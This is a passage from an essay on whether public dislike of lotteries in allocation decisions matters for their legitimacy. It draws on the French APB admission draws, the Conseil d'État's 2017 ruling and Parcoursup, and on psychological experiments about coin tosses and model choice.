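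In Ouest-France's *Mon projet d'avenir s'écroule* (2017), a pupil called Claire, who had lost a draw for sports science, complained that it was arbitrary for an algorithm, not her school record, to decide. The minister for higher education, Frédérique Vidal, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that no method of selection was more arbitrary than a draw. A speaker in one of the Assemblée's committees said that nothing was more unjust, because a draw ignores pupils' records, motivation and abilities.

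France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, took a more moderate view. In April 2017 the outgoing government had issued a circular authorising the draws. The court annulled it on 22 December, in a judgment quoted in AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 22 décembre 2017, n° 410561* (2017), a legal note from the Paris public hospitals. The court held that no law or principle forbids drawing lots between tied applicants. But it ruled that, because the statute listed only three criteria (home, family situation and preferences), officials could use lots only exceptionally and among a limited number of people. In 2017 officials had repeatedly drawn lots among several hundred. Students who had already enrolled generally kept their places.

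The grievances went beyond the use of chance. According to *Admission post-bac et accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, APB faced a "crisis of legitimacy". Its rules had become incomprehensible, and the ministry had withheld some information about how they worked. In August 2017 the French data protection regulator also ordered the ministry to stop making decisions about people by algorithm alone. The case therefore can't show how people would have reacted to a small draw with clear rules.

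The government replaced APB with Parcoursup, which opened in January 2018 and assesses whether applicants meet the requirements that universities set for each course. AFP's *Lancement de la nouvelle plateforme post-bac sur fond d'inquiétudes* (2018) reported that opponents were already calling for protests against it that month. Two years later, according to Mediapart's *La Cour des comptes dénonce l'opacité de Parcoursup* (2020), the audit court criticised how some courses ranked applicants. Some favoured applicants from particular secondary schools, on grounds such as the school's reputation. An applicant from a school with a poor reputation had the same chance as the others in a draw, but she could lose out on these courses because of that reputation, which had little to do with her.

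### Why people dislike draws

A draw may seem to waste information, as the speaker in the parliamentary committee argued. Keren and Teigen tested this by replacing the man and the older woman with two middle-aged women and leaving out who had caused the crash. Students then had no information favouring either patient, but they rated a coin toss at only 3.0 out of 10, compared with 3.3 for the original pair. Students who had already rated the original pair gave the coin toss 5.5 for the two women. People seem to care that there is no reason to prefer one patient mainly when they have a contrasting case in mind.

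Keren and Teigen also mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two treatments for a single cancer patient. People disliked this too, although there was no other patient to treat unfairly. They seem to expect a doctor to decide based on reasons, even when the reasons on each side are equally strong.

A draw also makes it harder to blame anyone, because nobody controls the result. That can be an advantage for the person deciding. In an experiment that Keren and Teigen cite, participants imagined having to give a piano to one of two sisters, and 63% preferred that someone else toss a coin, while 29% preferred to decide themselves. The sister who didn't get the piano might well feel differently, but none of these studies tested whether people who lose want somebody to blame.

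Meyer and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to be able to learn the right answer, so a random draw seems too crude. This would explain why 60% chose a more complex model, but not why the first model alone was more popular than choosing at random. Someone who will deal with the system only once has no better prospects under an arbitrarily chosen model than under a random choice. Meyer and colleagues think people may prefer the first model because they imagine dealing with the system repeatedly, or because they value a fixed model for being predictable and accountable.

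People may also accept chance more easily when they can't see it. A coin toss decided a semi-final of the 1968 European football championship, and the organisers disliked this so much that they replaced it with penalty kicks. Keren and Teigen argue that penalties are also largely a matter of luck, but that the players' skill hides it. If they are right, an unstable model could provoke fewer complaints than an open lottery, although the lottery is easier to justify.

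### What attitudes prove

Legitimacy can mean that people do accept an authority's decisions, or that they have good reason to. Those who think acceptance matters point out that the two are connected. A public housing office owes families a method it can justify to them. If most families still reject the method after hearing the justification, the office has some reason to doubt it. Widespread anger can also reveal a fault. Many French pupils felt something was wrong with the draws, and the Conseil d'État found that officials had used them far more widely than the law allowed.

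The reply is that an unpopular procedure can be fair. Keren and Teigen themselves think a coin toss was the most sensible choice in their medical scenarios, because it is quick and unbiased and gives both patients the same chance. Attitudes also depend on things that have no bearing on fairness. Students' support for the same procedure ranged from 30% to 78% depending on how it was described, and the New Zealand researchers' support depended on whether they had won. A majority can also accept an unfair rule that harms only a few people. Pupils from well-regarded schools had little reason to object when universities ranked applicants by school.

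The reply is right about fairness itself. If two families have equal claims to a home, a survey cannot make one claim stronger. But an office often has several fair methods available, such as a draw, the date of application or another assessment by a caseworker. The families' preferences are then a good reason to choose one of them.

Those preferences matter most when people understand the alternatives and don't yet know whether they will win. The 2019 applicants in New Zealand were close to that position. A housing office could ask families which method they prefer before it scores anyone. It could tell them that in a draw, a computer would shuffle the names, and show them how much the ranking changes when the office rebuilds its model. If most families still opposed the draw, that would not make it unfair, but the office would need a good reason to prefer it to another fair method.
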